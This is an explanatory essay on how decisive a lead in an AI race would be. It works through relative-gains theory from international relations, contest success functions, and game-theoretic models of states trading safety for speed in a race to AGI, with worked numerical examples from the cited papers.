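# How Decisive Is an AI Lead? Relative Gains, Catch-Up and the Evidence on Winner-Take-All Races

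## Relative gains and the meanings of a decisive lead

An AI race is a competition in which states or companies try to build more capable AI systems before their rivals do. Writers on the subject usually mean a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. Some of these writers expect whoever builds it first to dominate everyone else for good, while others expect the rest to catch up, perhaps within months. The disagreement affects whether rivals could ever agree to slow down, and it connects to an older puzzle in international relations about why a state would refuse a bargain that makes it better off.

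A state's absolute gain is what it gets from an outcome, and its relative gain is what it gets compared with its rival. An Open University course text quotes Kenneth Waltz, the main theorist of structural realism, arguing in 1979 that a state worries about any division of gains that may favour others. Structural realists trace this worry to anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their promises. Their opponents, the neoliberal institutionalists, assume that states care mostly about their absolute gains, and so think cooperation is easier to reach.

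### Grieco's formula

Joseph Grieco, a realist, put the worry into a formula in 1988. A state's utility (the score by which it ranks outcomes) is its own gain, less a penalty for falling behind:

utility = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain)

A state's utility can be written as U = V − k(R − V), where V is the state's own gain, R is its rival's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies.

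Suppose a treaty would bring a state 3 units of wealth and its rival 5, a gap of 2. At k = 1 the state's utility is 3 − 2 = 1, which is higher than the 0 it gets without a treaty, so it signs. At k = 2 its utility is 3 − 4 = −1, so it refuses, although the treaty would have made it 3 units richer. The state's decision changes at k = 1.5, its own gain divided by the gap. The gap adds to the rival's utility, which at k = 1 is 5 + 2 = 7.

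Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that the formula does not match Grieco's prose, in which a state declines any arrangement from which its partners seem likely to gain more. Lieshout's counterexample is a deal worth 25 units to one state and 60 to the other. At k = 0.7 the first state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Under the formula, refusal depends on how large the gap is, which seems a better account of how governments behave than the rule in Grieco's prose.

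Lieshout's other complaint is harder to fix. Grieco measured gains from zero, but Lieshout argued that a state should measure them from what it expects to happen without the deal. A state that faces certain destruction by a common enemy will join an ally that gains far more from the alliance than it does. In the treaty example, if having no treaty were worth −2 to the state, it would sign even at k = 2, since the treaty's value of −1 is better than −2. This matters for AI because the race, with whatever dangers it brings, continues if a government refuses an agreement. A government that compares a treaty with today's position is therefore using the wrong baseline.

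### Where the sensitivity comes from

Grieco's formula takes k as given. A scholar who assumes a high k will predict different behaviour from one who assumes zero, and observing trade or treaties will not easily settle which assumption is right. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, prefers the economists' approach. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm under perfect competition both maximise profit, and they explain the difference in conduct by the market each firm faces.

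Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) uses a simple game to show how states that want only wealth for themselves can still care about relative gains. Two states trade over more than one period, and either may turn to force. The further ahead a state comes out of the earlier trade, the better its prospects if it does. Changing the constraints on the states, without changing their preferences, alters both how much they care about relative gains and how far they can cooperate.

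A state that has gained more from an unequal deal compares what it would lose by fighting with what it could take. If its losses would be small enough, it attacks, and the other state loses much of what it gained. The other state anticipates this and rejects the deal at the start, even though the deal would otherwise have left it better off. When fighting would be damaging enough, neither state has reason to attack, and both can safely accept the same deal.

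A made-up example shows how this produces a k. The rival can later try to seize 10 units from the state, and would lose almost nothing by fighting. Each unit of gap from the earlier treaty adds 10 percentage points to the rival's chance of success. The treaty that gives the state 3 and the rival 5 leaves a gap of 2, so the state has a 20% chance of losing 10 units, an expected loss of 2. Its total is 1, the same as Grieco's result at k = 1, even though this state does not mind being behind in itself. If each unit of gap adds 20 points instead, the expected loss is 4 and the total is −1, as at k = 2. Here k is the state's expected loss from each unit of the rival's lead.

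Now suppose that fighting would use up 5 of the rival's units. An attack would win it only 4 on average, so it would not attack, and the state can treat k as zero and sign. With a gap of 3, the expected winnings would be 6, attacking would be worthwhile again, and the state would refuse to sign. So a state in Powell's situation may ignore gaps up to some size but greatly fear larger ones, whereas Grieco's penalty grows in proportion to the gap.

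The threat can develop more slowly than an invasion. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* explains how this can happen through trade. Trade creates a surplus, and each government chooses whether to spend its share on schools and hospitals or on weapons. Because power is relative, a state facing very lopsided terms may prefer not to trade at all. An AI lead could work in much the same way. The surplus would be better software or cheaper research, which the leader might or might not use against its rival.

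According to the 2024 blog post, Powell went further in 1994, arguing that scholars had been mistaking an effect for a cause. In his view, how much a state worries about relative gains depends on its security environment, including the offence-defence balance (whether attackers or defenders have the easier task), and scholars need to explain this dependence. The post follows the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner in favouring dropping the distinction between relative and absolute gains altogether. On this argument, anything worth fighting over can be divided, and any division gives one side more only by giving the other less, so all such gains are relative. That seems right for a border or for political supremacy. It is less convincing for an agreement that lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt both sides, since neither side's extra safety reduces the other's.

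### More than two states

The discussion so far has involved two states. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but showed that the effect weakens considerably with more competitors. He also found that relative gains matter much less when the underlying situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

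A rough calculation shows why the number of states matters. Suppose a state compares its gain with the average gain of all the others. With one rival, the treaty that gives the state 3 and the rival 5 yields the state a utility of −1 at k = 2. If a third state stays outside the treaty and gains nothing, the average gain of the other two is 2.5, and the first state's utility rises to 3 − 2 × (2.5 − 3) = 4. It has fallen 2 units behind its partner but moved 3 units ahead of the outsider. A state that refuses such deals while others accept them ends up behind everyone who signed.

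Snidal's result depends heavily on this averaging, which treats the outsider as just as dangerous as the partner. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged the result on other grounds. He argued that states care about percentage gains, so that 3 units to an economy of 100 count for more than 5 units to an economy of 500, and that new states now come from the break-up of old ones. Under those assumptions, relative-gains concerns can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states rises. Liberman (1996), by contrast, argued in *Trading with the Enemy* that with several great powers and shifting alliances, a state can seldom make itself safer by cutting back economic cooperation. He expected security worries not to hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, a forecast that is hard to reconcile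 with the limits the United States has put on chip exports to China since 2022.

For AI, then, the number of serious competitors matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that models the choice between racing and pausing, includes only two states, on the grounds that few places have the computing power and talent. If that is right, AI is the case in which Snidal himself expected relative gains to matter. If companies in other countries can stay close to the leaders, a lead over one rival is worth less, and a concession to that rival does less harm.

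### What "decisive" can mean

Powell's argument depends mainly on what a rival could do with its lead. People who write about AI tend to approach this question by asking whether a lead would be "decisive", but they use the word in at least four senses, and the lead in a given race can be highly decisive in one sense and much less so in another.

*Contest decisiveness* is how sharply a small lead in performance raises the probability of winning the race. Economists represent it with the parameter m in a contest success function, which calculates each competitor's chance of winning from everyone's performance. When m = 0, all competitors have the same chance regardless of performance, and as m approaches infinity, the leader's chance approaches 100%.

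*Winner's advantage*, or W, is the share of the prize that the loser misses out on, provided the race does not end in a catastrophe for everybody. At W = 0 the loser still gets all the benefits, and at W = 1 the winner takes all.

*Persistence* is how long a lead lasts, and *conversion* is how much market, economic or military power a lead in AI capability produces. A country may have the best models by every test and still see little change in its economic output or its army, because its firms and ministries have not worked out how to use them.

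Suppose two states are racing to build an AI system that finds flaws in software. The technology is so predictable that whoever is a week ahead in June is certain to finish first, and the loser gets nothing while the winner has the only such system. Contest decisiveness and the winner's advantage are both as high as they can be. The race is winner-take-all in the full sense, but the advantage lasts only three months, until the loser finishes an equally good system.

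How much a rival should fear losing an AI race depends on whether the winner can turn its lead into a lasting advantage. Three months of sole access to a system that finds software flaws might let the winner break into its rival's military networks and stay there for years, while the same lead with a better translation program would probably change nothing.

In the opposite case, a small lead hardly affects who wins, but the prize lasts. Suppose we measure a lead's value in months of sole possession. In the three-month race, a week's lead raises the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so it is worth half of three months, or 1.5. In a noisy race for a twenty-year monopoly, the same lead might raise the chance only from 50% to 55%, but it would be worth 5% of 240 months, or 12. A government that cared only about expected months of sole possession would have eight times as much reason to fight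 for the lead in the noisy race. Anyone who argues that states must race because a small lead settles who wins has left out persistence, which in this example matters more than contest decisiveness.

Published models often combine several of these in one number. Roussel and colleagues have a separate parameter for uncertainty, which works somewhat like contest decisiveness: as it approaches zero, the better-placed state becomes certain to win. But their W is meant to capture hostility between the two states, benefits that spill over to the loser, and the speed with which winning turns into a military advantage. It therefore includes some conversion, and the model has no separate parameter for how long the advantage lasts. The direction of their results fits Powell. With a lower W, a mutual pause is stable even when the states expect less harm from losing control of the AI, and near-certainty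 about who will win encourages both sides to race. However, a lower W could mean friendlier states, more widely shared benefits or slower-arriving weapons, and a government would need quite different policies to bring about each of those.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The most extreme idea of a decisive lead comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". In the terms above, conversion is total, and the lead persists as long as the dominant party can keep its position, since nobody is left who could challenge it. The definition implies nothing about contest decisiveness, because an actor might gain such an advantage by luck after a race that anyone could have won. It also does not require a decisive economic advantage, meaning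 an economic lead that widens by its own feedback until the follower cannot restore the balance, because an actor could in principle reach domination by military means alone.

The capability needed for a decisive lead also depends on what everyone else can do. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The same must hold from one year to the next. If other powers improve their own AI and harden their networks, a system that would have let its owner dominate in one year might give it only an edge a few years later.

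The possibility of such an advantage affects cooperation before anyone attains it. Repetition is the usual reason to hope for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. In the 2024 blog post's version, two players who both defect lose 5 each per round, and two who both cooperate lose 1 each. Over three rounds, each player loses 15 if both always defect and 3 if both always cooperate, so players who expect to meet again can gain by cooperating. But the post adds that a game in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because there may be no next round. A state that thinks its rival is one step from a decisive strategic advantage cannot count on being able to punish a broken promise later.

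Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, show how much of the case for racing hangs on this one idea. They list four assumptions behind it:

- building AGI soon is technically feasible;
- sole control of AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage;
- a nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage;
- some other actor is racing already, or probably will.

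The claim about sole control assumes that AGI would automate most or all labour, that large numbers of AGI systems would speed up economic and technological progress, and that economic and technological superiority would lead to military superiority. Any of these steps could fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that without a decisive strategic advantage there is, strictly speaking, no race, just as there is no GDP race, because there is no finish line. Losing would also be much less frightening, since the winner could not dominate the other nations, which might catch up in time.

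In their payoff table, both sides get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is therefore better whatever the other side does. They caution that only the order of the numbers matters, and the order depends on the lead being worth a lot. Suppose the lone racer's lead fades within months while the added risk of an accident remains, so that its payoff drops from 4 to 2.5. A state that trusts its rival to hold back now does better by holding back too (3 against 2.5). A state that expects its rival to race still races, because 2 is better than 0. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust, which treaties and inspections have some chance of solving.

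### Lasting leads and passing ones

Those who think an AI lead would be permanent expect AI systems to take over AI research at some point. The leader's progress would then speed up further progress, causing an intelligence explosion that no follower could match. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in a 2024 essay on the coming decade of AI that "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage", and he thought the free world's survival depended on who got it first. The essay is said to have been influential in US policy circles.

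One view is that relative gains are temporary, because rivals can see what works for the leader and reproduce it sooner and more cheaply than they could have discovered it themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lean this way, and question whether winning a race to AGI would allow complete domination over the losers.

The temporary view relies on diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge or systems to others. Researchers publish papers or change employers, and spies steal files. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A rival can also use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model. A fast follower is a competitor that stays close behind by copying or adapting what the leader has shown to work. It avoids the expense of the leader's failed experiments, but it needs someone else to go first and cannot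 take the lead by copying alone. The leader can partly control diffusion by no longer publishing, guarding its files better or keeping its best models in-house, though it usually loses some customers and outside scrutiny as a result.

Even without copying, a lead may be subject to diminishing returns. Each improvement may take more research than the last, slowing the leader while the follower is still making easier improvements. Or improvements may continue at the same rate but add less and less usable power. For example, a government that can already read all of its rival's mail gains little from reading it faster. Lieshout similarly assumed that the more of a good a state has, the less it wants another unit, and he used this to explain why states do not pursue the means of security without end. A decisive strategic advantage would be an exception. If there is a threshold at which one side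 can disarm all the others, the step that crosses it is worth more than any step before it, and a follower that has watched the leader's gains shrink for years could misjudge how close that step is.

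## Race models played once: what a small lead is worth

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies competitors who spend resources to win a prize. It began as the study of lobbying for government favours, and economists now also apply it to wars, lawsuits and patent races. Its basic tool is the contest success function.

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the best-known version in 1980. It depends on the ratio of the two efforts:

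chance of winning = (own effort)^r ÷ [(own effort)^r + (rival's effort)^r]

The exponent r sets how decisive the contest is here. Suppose one state spends 60 on a race and its rival spends 40. The first state has a 60% chance of winning at r = 1, 69% at r = 2, and 88% at r = 5.

A higher r also makes both states spend more. If two equal states compete for a prize worth V to each, each adds effort until one more unit of spending raises its expected prize by one unit, which happens at an effort of rV/4. For a prize of 100 and r = 1, each spends 25 and expects to come out 25 ahead. At r = 2, each spends 50 and expects to gain nothing, because their combined spending equals the value of the prize. Above r = 2, the formula no longer describes a stable outcome. Each state would expect a loss and would rather stay out, but if one stayed out, the other could win with almost no effort, so both end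 up varying their effort at random. Sorokin and Matros (2026) point out in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* that as r grows without limit, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the highest bid always wins and the losers also forfeit their bids.

*Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (Dickson et al., 2018) distinguishes a 60% chance of taking everything from a certain 60% share. A state that cares only about its average payoff would spend the same in both cases. The difference is large for AI, since a trailing state sure of 40% of the market has much less to fear than one with a 60% chance of getting nothing.

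### Ratios and differences

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected to one implication of Tullock's formula. A state that spends nothing is certain to lose to a rival that spends a penny, so two states could never leave a prize uncontested, and neither could ever surrender. Both things happen. He proposed a second family of formulas that depend on the difference between the efforts:

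chance of winning = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−m × (own effort − rival's effort))]

If two sides raise their efforts from 10 and 20 to 110 and 120, the weaker side's chance of winning rises from 33% to 48% under the ratio form with r = 1, because a gap of 10 matters less when both efforts are large. Under the difference form, its chance stays at about 40% when m, the decisiveness of the contest, is 0.04. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited something like an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts in which the beaten side has refuges, information is poor and the victor tires.

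Under the difference form, peace is possible if m is low enough. With a prize of 100 and m = 0.04, the first unit of effort raises a state's chance of winning by one percentage point. That increase is worth 1, the same as the unit of effort, so neither state gains by starting to arm. At m = 0.08 the first unit is worth 2, and both states arm.

The same formula explains why a decisive contest is fiercest between near-equals. A small increase in effort raises the chance of winning by m × p × (1 − p) times that increase, where p is the current chance, and this gain is largest at p = 50%. At m = 10, a state that is level with its rival gains 2.5 percentage points from an extra 0.01 of effort, while a state that is 0.5 behind gains less than 0.07 points and so has almost no reason to try. At m = 1, the level state gains 0.25 points and the trailing state 0.24, so being behind hardly affects the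 incentive to try.

A competitor with little to gain may therefore give up. In Hirshleifer's example, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, with m = 0.04. The first side spends about 66 and has a 93% chance of winning. The second spends nothing and accepts a 7% chance, since keeping up would cost more than it is worth. The two sides in this example differ in how much they value the prize, but a head start has a similar effect. In a working paper on innovation races, Rasmusen found that the leader tries harder than the follower, but that both try hardest when they are even.

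Work by Sorokin and Matros gives some reason to distrust this result. They show that in Tullock's formula the leader's extra effort always makes the follower's effort less effective, whatever the value of r. They call this suppression, and think it fits research races with strong patents. Where knowledge leaks through imitation, reverse engineering and staff changing jobs, the leader's research should make the follower's more effective, which they call empowerment. Hirshleifer's formula does not allow for empowerment either, whatever the gap between the two sides. So when a model built on one of these formulas predicts that followers become discouraged, part of the prediction comes from the choice of formula, and it is the part that matters most for a fast follower in AI.

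### Paying for speed with safety

A state racing to build something dangerous can speed up by cutting corners as well as by spending more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 technical report; journal article 2016) models teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score always wins, so m is infinite. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 minus its "enmity", which is the same as the winner's advantage W.

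Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and W is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower has to cut its own to just under 0.3 to overtake. Winning that way would be worth 0.3 to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so the follower has no reason to overtake, but it would if the leader were any more careful. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by W, up to a maximum of 1. With W at 0.9, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 67%.

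In this example the leader's expected payoff is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.3, so the difference equals the lead of 0.3. At W = 0.9 the payoffs fall to 0.33 and 0.03, but the difference is still 0.3. A higher W makes both sides much worse off without changing the leader's relative gain, which equals its lead as long as the lead is smaller than W. The leader is certain to win, but the follower's readiness to cut corners forces the leader to give up safety to stay in front, so a tiny lead is worth only a tiny amount even in the most decisive race.

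More competitors make disaster more likely. With W at 1, capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone's capability known, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. This differs from Snidal's finding that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, because his extra states make any one partner in a deal less important, whereas every extra team in this model is another rival for a single prize. Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking desperate risks.

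### Adding luck

Research is too unpredictable for the highest score always to win, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, put Hirshleifer's difference formula into the same model. A state's performance (k in their notation, unrelated to Grieco's k) is its capability minus its safety level, and its chance of winning depends on the performance gap and on m. A gap of 0.1 gives the leader a 52% chance at m = 1, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − η, where η is the same quantity as W. They expect m to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when the technology is the next version of an existing one.

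As m grows without limit, the two states' choices approach those in the earlier model, where the leader's safety level is its lead divided by W and the follower's is that number multiplied by 1 − W. At moderate m there is usually no simple formula, but there is one when the states have equal capability and both know it. Their payoffs imply that each chooses a safety level of 2 ÷ (W × m), capped at 1 (full safety). With W at 0.9, both are fully safe at m = 2. The safety level is 0.44 at m = 5 and 0.22 at m = 10, where the chance of disaster is 78%.

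Decisiveness (m) and the winner's advantage (W) appear in that formula only as a product, so halving either one makes a race between equals safer by the same amount. Tullock's rV/4 has the same structure, with r multiplying the prize. A state's incentive to race depends on how far a little extra speed shifts its odds, multiplied by how much it would lose by coming second, so even a race with a very high m is harmless if second place is nearly as good as first.

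Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states do not know their rivals' capabilities, disaster risk always rises with m, unless the risk is zero. When states do know them, they prove only that the risk is higher at very large m than at m near zero.

### Knowing where the rival stands

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when the highest score always wins:

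| Capabilities range from 0 to | W | Nobody knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because a team that does not know whether it is ahead cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it. Knowing both capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own in the middle row, where W is high and capabilities vary widely, but less dangerous in the bottom row.

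Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the middle row. When states know each other's capabilities, danger arises if two of them are closely matched. When each knows only its own capability, weak states take the risks, and in a fully decisive race a weak state wins only if its rival is weak too. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that both states are weak falls faster than the chance that they are closely matched.

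This ordering reverses when luck plays a larger part in the race. As m falls, two states that know they are level have more reason to be careful, because cutting corners no longer settles the result. The caution of states that know only their own capability increases more slowly. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public knowledge was more dangerous only above m = 6. Proposals that the United States and China be open about their AI programmes would therefore reduce risk in a race that depends heavily on luck, but might increase it in a very decisive one.

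They illustrate the two effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviets had 4. The opposite example is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, which publicly showed that the two countries were close, and the United States sped up. These cases fit the theory, but almost any outcome would fit some value of m, and nobody has measured m for missiles or satellites.

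### To race or to pause

Roussel and colleagues use almost the same payoffs to ask when two states would pause development of superintelligence. Their W is η, and their uncertainty parameter σ is 1/m, so σ = 0.1 means m = 10. One of the two states always wins in their formula, so σ measures only how much the winner depends on luck, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

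They make two changes. First, a state can only pause, with a safety level of 1, or race, with a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Second, a catastrophe is a loss of C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, so a state can consider catastrophe much worse than losing the race. The table gives a state's expected payoff when the two states have equal capability, σ is 0.1 and C is 1.

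| W | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.32 | Both race |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.49 | Both pause, or both race |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | Both pause |

At W = 0.9, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer a mutual pause. At W = 0.5, each does better by matching the other's choice. At W = 0.1, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does.

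If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, which adds 0.32 × W to its expected payoff. But a racer that wins has a 15% chance of ending with −1 instead of 1, an average loss of 0.3. Since it wins 82% of the time, racing also lowers its expected payoff by 0.245. The gain exceeds the loss when W is above 0.77, so a mutual pause is then unstable.

If the rival is racing, a state that pauses cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%. It avoids the average loss of 0.3 only in the 18% of cases in which it still wins, which is worth 0.055. In return it gives up 0.32 × 0.85 × W, or 0.27 × W, where the 0.85 is included because W makes no difference if the winner's AI causes a catastrophe. The gain and the loss are equal at W = 0.20. When W is below about 0.20, pausing is better whatever the rival does. Above about 0.77, racing is the only stable outcome, and in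 between both outcomes are stable. The two boundaries differ because a state that pauses alone does little to protect itself from the rival's recklessness.

Decisiveness moves both boundaries. At σ = 0.2, or m = 5, a state that races alone has only a 68% chance of winning, and racing is never the only stable outcome, even if the winner takes all. Pausing is always better below W = 0.63. If the better performer is certain to win, pausing is never the better reply to a racing rival, and racing is the only stable outcome above W = 0.60. Even then, two equal states are bound to race only if they believe that the loser would forgo more than 60% of the prize.

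Both figures depend on the 15% risk and on C. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers and admit that such surveys are very uncertain. With a 5% risk and a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, the boundaries at σ = 0.1 become 0.51 and 0.32, so a lower risk makes mutual racing inevitable at a much lower W. In a winner-take-all race with the original 15% risk, a mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does only when a catastrophe is nearly 9 times as bad.

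Now suppose one state is ahead by 0.2, with W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 and C = 1. The leader does better by pausing and the follower by racing, whatever the other does. The leader will probably win anyway, while racing against a paused leader raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

This follower behaves very differently from Hirshleifer's, who gave up. In Hirshleifer's model the follower uses up resources whether it wins or loses, so a hopeless effort is a waste. In the safety models a state's own recklessness harms it only if it wins, so a state that is far behind has little to lose by gambling. Real AI programmes cost a great deal of money even when they fail, and a follower that has to find that money would be more cautious than these models suggest.

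The model also treats C and W as separate, which seems doubtful. The usual reason to race is the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this belief also implies that racing raises the risk of war between great powers. If so, C should rise with W. Raising W from 0.5 to 1 makes a mutual pause unstable if C stays at 1, but the pause would remain stable if C also rose from 1 to 2. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which both sides want to hold back but each must trust the other to do so.

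### Returns before the finish line

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, use a simpler model. Exactly one of two countries will build AGI, and each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first mover gets A, the second mover gets B, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival gets there first with probability x, which is below 50%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

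(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is again the amount by which speed shifts the odds, multiplied by the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs. Say A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. Accelerating against a baseline rival is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12. If the shared cost is 10, both accelerate. If it is 15, each would keep to the baseline as long as the other did. If B were 80, because the second country could soon adopt the same technology, accelerating against a baseline rival would be worth only 4, and a cost of 5 would be enough to deter it.

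In Abraham and colleagues' one-shot game, mutual acceleration is always stable, however high the cost, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model it can be unstable. This is because Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries bear the full cost as soon as one accelerates, even if the careful country wins the race. A country that expects its rival to accelerate therefore gains no safety by holding back. They conclude that to cooperate, countries need a way to verify what their rival is doing.

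They then let the game run over several rounds. In each round AGI either arrives or does not, and until it does, both countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI. If each country must commit to one pace until AGI arrives, a mutual baseline is stable if

(chance of AGI this round ÷ chance of no AGI) × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c] < interim return when both keep to the baseline − interim return to a lone accelerator

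With the figures above and a cost of 10, accelerating has a net value of 2 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each round, the left side is 0.5, so the baseline must earn at least 0.5 more per round than accelerating alone would. At a 50% chance, it must earn at least 2 more, because ordinary profits count for less when AGI seems near.

A lone accelerator would probably earn at least as much as a country that takes its time, unless its rushed products fail. If it earns more, a mutual baseline requires a cost high enough to outweigh the prize. A cost of 15, for example, makes the bracket −3. With a 20% chance of AGI per round, the baseline then holds only if the lone accelerator's extra income is below 0.75 per round. With a 5% chance, it must be below 0.16. In this case a more distant AGI makes cooperation harder, because the countries are mostly competing over today's profits.

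Cooperation is easier if countries can react to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a pact in which both countries keep to the baseline until one breaks it, after which both accelerate permanently. With a cost of 10 and a 20% chance of AGI per round, a country that breaks the pact improves its odds for only one round, which is worth 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 on average, plus one round of extra income. But it also makes the cost of 10 certain. The pact can therefore hold even where the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, provided each country would notice the other accelerating. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), extends its own games to dangers that accumulate on the way to AGI, and suggests that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

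### What the models take as given

None of these papers estimates m or W. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and infer it from how confident scientists and officials sounded, as in the run-up to the atomic bomb. Roussel and colleagues plot their results at W = 1 and 0.7 and at σ = 0.1 and 0.2. Their advice changes greatly between these values, and they give no reason to think that a real AI race has any of them. Contest theory doesn't supply the numbers either. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya found that economists can derive the family of functions that includes Tullock's in four ways, among them from axioms and from random noise, but the formula still needs a value for its exponent.

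The models also assume that cutting corners makes a state faster. Abraham and colleagues note that it might instead cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the state down. If so, x could rise towards 50% and there would be less reason to accelerate.

A third assumption is that the race ends when somebody builds the decisive system. In most versions, only the winner's carelessness matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level count too. If the two states' choices count equally, W is 0.9 and neither knows its own capability, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner's counts, because it bears the full burden of being careful but gets only part of the benefit. Roussel and colleagues mention the same problem as a limitation, since a country that has lost may go on to build its own superintelligence.

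The loser also never catches up. Even in the multi-round version, a country that accelerates for one round carries no head start into the next, and the first arrival of AGI fixes both countries' payoffs. Abraham and colleagues say they left out any second-mover advantage, and that including one could change the game.

These models can represent a temporary lead as a value of W. Suppose superintelligence brought equal benefits every year for ten years. If the loser got nothing for the first two years and full benefits afterwards, W would be 0.2. With the risk and decisiveness that Roussel and colleagues use, that is just low enough for pausing to be better whatever the rival does. If the loser got nothing for the first eight years, W would be 0.8 and both states would race. This calculation leaves out Powell's worry that a winner might use its two-year lead to stop the loser from ever getting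 the benefits.

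## Race models played over time: how a follower catches up

When a race lasts many rounds, competitors can see who is ahead and decide each round whether to continue. Economists have mostly studied such races through patents, where companies pay for research until one makes a discovery, and the first to patent it takes most of the reward. The earliest models assumed that a company's past research had no effect on its present chance of success. No company could get ahead, so they all kept competing until one succeeded. If past research does improve a company's chances, a lead can change how both sides behave long before anyone wins.

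### When a small lead ends the race

In the 1983 paper *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues analysed two companies whose chances of making a discovery grow with the time each has spent on research. One company started slightly earlier. Research would be profitable for either company alone, but both would lose money if neither quit before the discovery. Under these conditions, the later company drops out at once, however small its rival's head start. Economists call this ε-preemption, where ε (epsilon) means an arbitrarily small amount.

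Suppose the patent is worth 100, and the leader would win 51% of the time if both companies stayed to the end. At the start, each would expect to spend 55 in total by staying, so the leader would expect to lose 4 and the follower 6. The expected remaining cost falls as both gain experience and get closer to the discovery. When it reaches 50, the leader expects to gain 1 by continuing and the follower expects to lose 1. The leader is certain to stay from then on, so the follower will quit. Because the follower can foresee this from the start, it saves money by quitting immediately.

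In a one-round race, a lead that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51% would be worth 1% of the prize. In this model, the same lead wins the whole race, because the follower can never become the favourite. Harris and Vickers found a similar result in 1985 in a model where competitors take turns choosing how much to spend. But the result holds only if the two competitors cannot both expect to profit from racing. Two governments that each valued AGI at far more than the cost of developing it would both stay in the race.

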